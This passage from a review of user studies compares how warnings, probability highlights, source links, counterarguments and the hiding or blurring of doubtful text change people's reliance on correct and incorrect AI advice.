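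One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a one-sentence reminder to verify it. The third saw advice with tokens whose generation probability was below about 37% in red and other tokens below about 61% in pink. The fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives the LSAT results only for cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

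| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a fixed warning | 71% | 56% |
| With highlights | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlights made people reject more wrong advice (p = 0.01), but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice (p = 0.1). This is roughly what we would expect if highlights made people doubt all advice more, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI were right in nine out of ten of these disagreements, people would choose correctly in 53% of them with highlights, compared with 64% with plain advice and 70% with the fixed warning.

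On the LSAT questions, only the warning significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04). No display did so on the jar task. The evidence for the warning is weak because the result was one of 36 comparisons and rests on two questions. Bo and colleagues compared each display only with plain advice, so they did not test the warning against highlights.

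The warning contained no information about any particular answer, so if its benefit is real, it probably came from people reading the advice more carefully. It also added very little text. Highlights slowed people down and were the only addition that lowered ratings of the advice on all three measures (accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made people feel). On the LSAT questions, people with highlights gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

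The experiment's design put highlights at a disadvantage. They were based on raw generation probabilities, which had already failed to help programmers, and the researchers asked people not to consult anything else, so the highlights could not lead anyone to look up a doubtful claim. The design was more favorable to the warning, since each person saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues caution that people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it.

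### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources give readers a way to find out what is true, which hedges and highlights do not. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI was right on half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw all four versions. People could open the links but not search the web.

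| Share who agreed with the AI | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is what a display meant to support appropriate reliance should do. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

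Even so, people with sources alone accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The questions were unusually misleading, because the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

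Links also affected people who did not read them. Some participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, so irrelevant links could make a false claim more convincing. Another effect was that 29 participants said they rejected answers that had no sources. Everyone saw answers with and without links, so a missing link stood out more than it would in a tool that always provides them. Checking links also took time, adding about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, for answers without an explanation.

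Readers may doubt an answer that contradicts itself, even without any extra display. Three of the AI's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones (p = 0.002). The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. Most people still accepted the self-contradictory answers, perhaps because they missed the contradiction. The researchers suggest highlighting such passages, as the tool by Mei and colleagues does when two statements seem to conflict.

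An AI can also give arguments against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Those who saw only arguments in favour accepted 75% and about 58%. This suggests that counterarguments reduce overreliance but somewhat increase underreliance. However, each group had only 25 people, so these differences have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The study also did not include highlights.

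### Removing or blurring doubtful text

Highlights leave a probable error on the page for the reader to deal with. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested whether it is better to hide the error. The study gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Each person read four biographies and judged one statement about each as correct or incorrect. Participants could open a Wikipedia page to check.

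Five groups saw different versions of the biographies. One group saw the original text, one saw it with false statements in orange, and one saw it with true statements in blue. For the fourth group, the researchers replaced false statements with "[..]". For the fifth, they made false statements vague enough to be true, for example by changing "moved to Paris in 1950" to "moved to another country in the 1950s".

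| Version | Correct judgements | Trust (1 to 5) | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False statements highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True statements highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False statements removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False statements made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People who saw the removed or vague versions made significantly more correct judgements than those who saw the false statements highlighted. They also trusted the system more than the other three groups did, which was justified because their text no longer contained the errors. However, none of the three versions differed significantly from the original text in how many correct judgements people made.

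That score is still surprising, because the orange marks came from human annotators who had labelled every fact. Anyone who rejected the orange statements and accepted the rest would have got everything right. Some people may have misread the colour or not trusted it. Fewer people who saw the marks opened the Wikipedia page, but this difference could be due to chance.

The perfect labels helped the other two versions even more. A real tool would also remove true statements, and readers could not see what they had lost. If it removed the fifth of spans that SpanUQ scored as most doubtful, about half of the removed spans would be true. If a true statement is highlighted instead, the reader can check it and keep it.

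Blurring does less damage. In the Lake Geneva answer, changing "210 metres" to "more than 200 metres" would turn a false statement into a true one. Changing the correct "580 square kilometres" to "several hundred" would lose detail but not mislead anyone. However, the reader would see no sign of the change. Blurring is also hard to automate, and Do and Geyer corrected the vague versions by hand before showing them to anyone.

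Readers may not notice what a tool leaves out. People rated the biographies with gaps at 3.07 out of 5 for completeness and the originals at 3.45, a difference that could be due to chance. They knew almost nothing about the people described, so they could hardly tell whether an important fact was missing. Similarly, a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug might not notice if the tool removed a true warning about a side effect. Do and Geyer suggest letting readers point at the text to reveal what the tool has hidden, but they have not tested whether people would use this feature.
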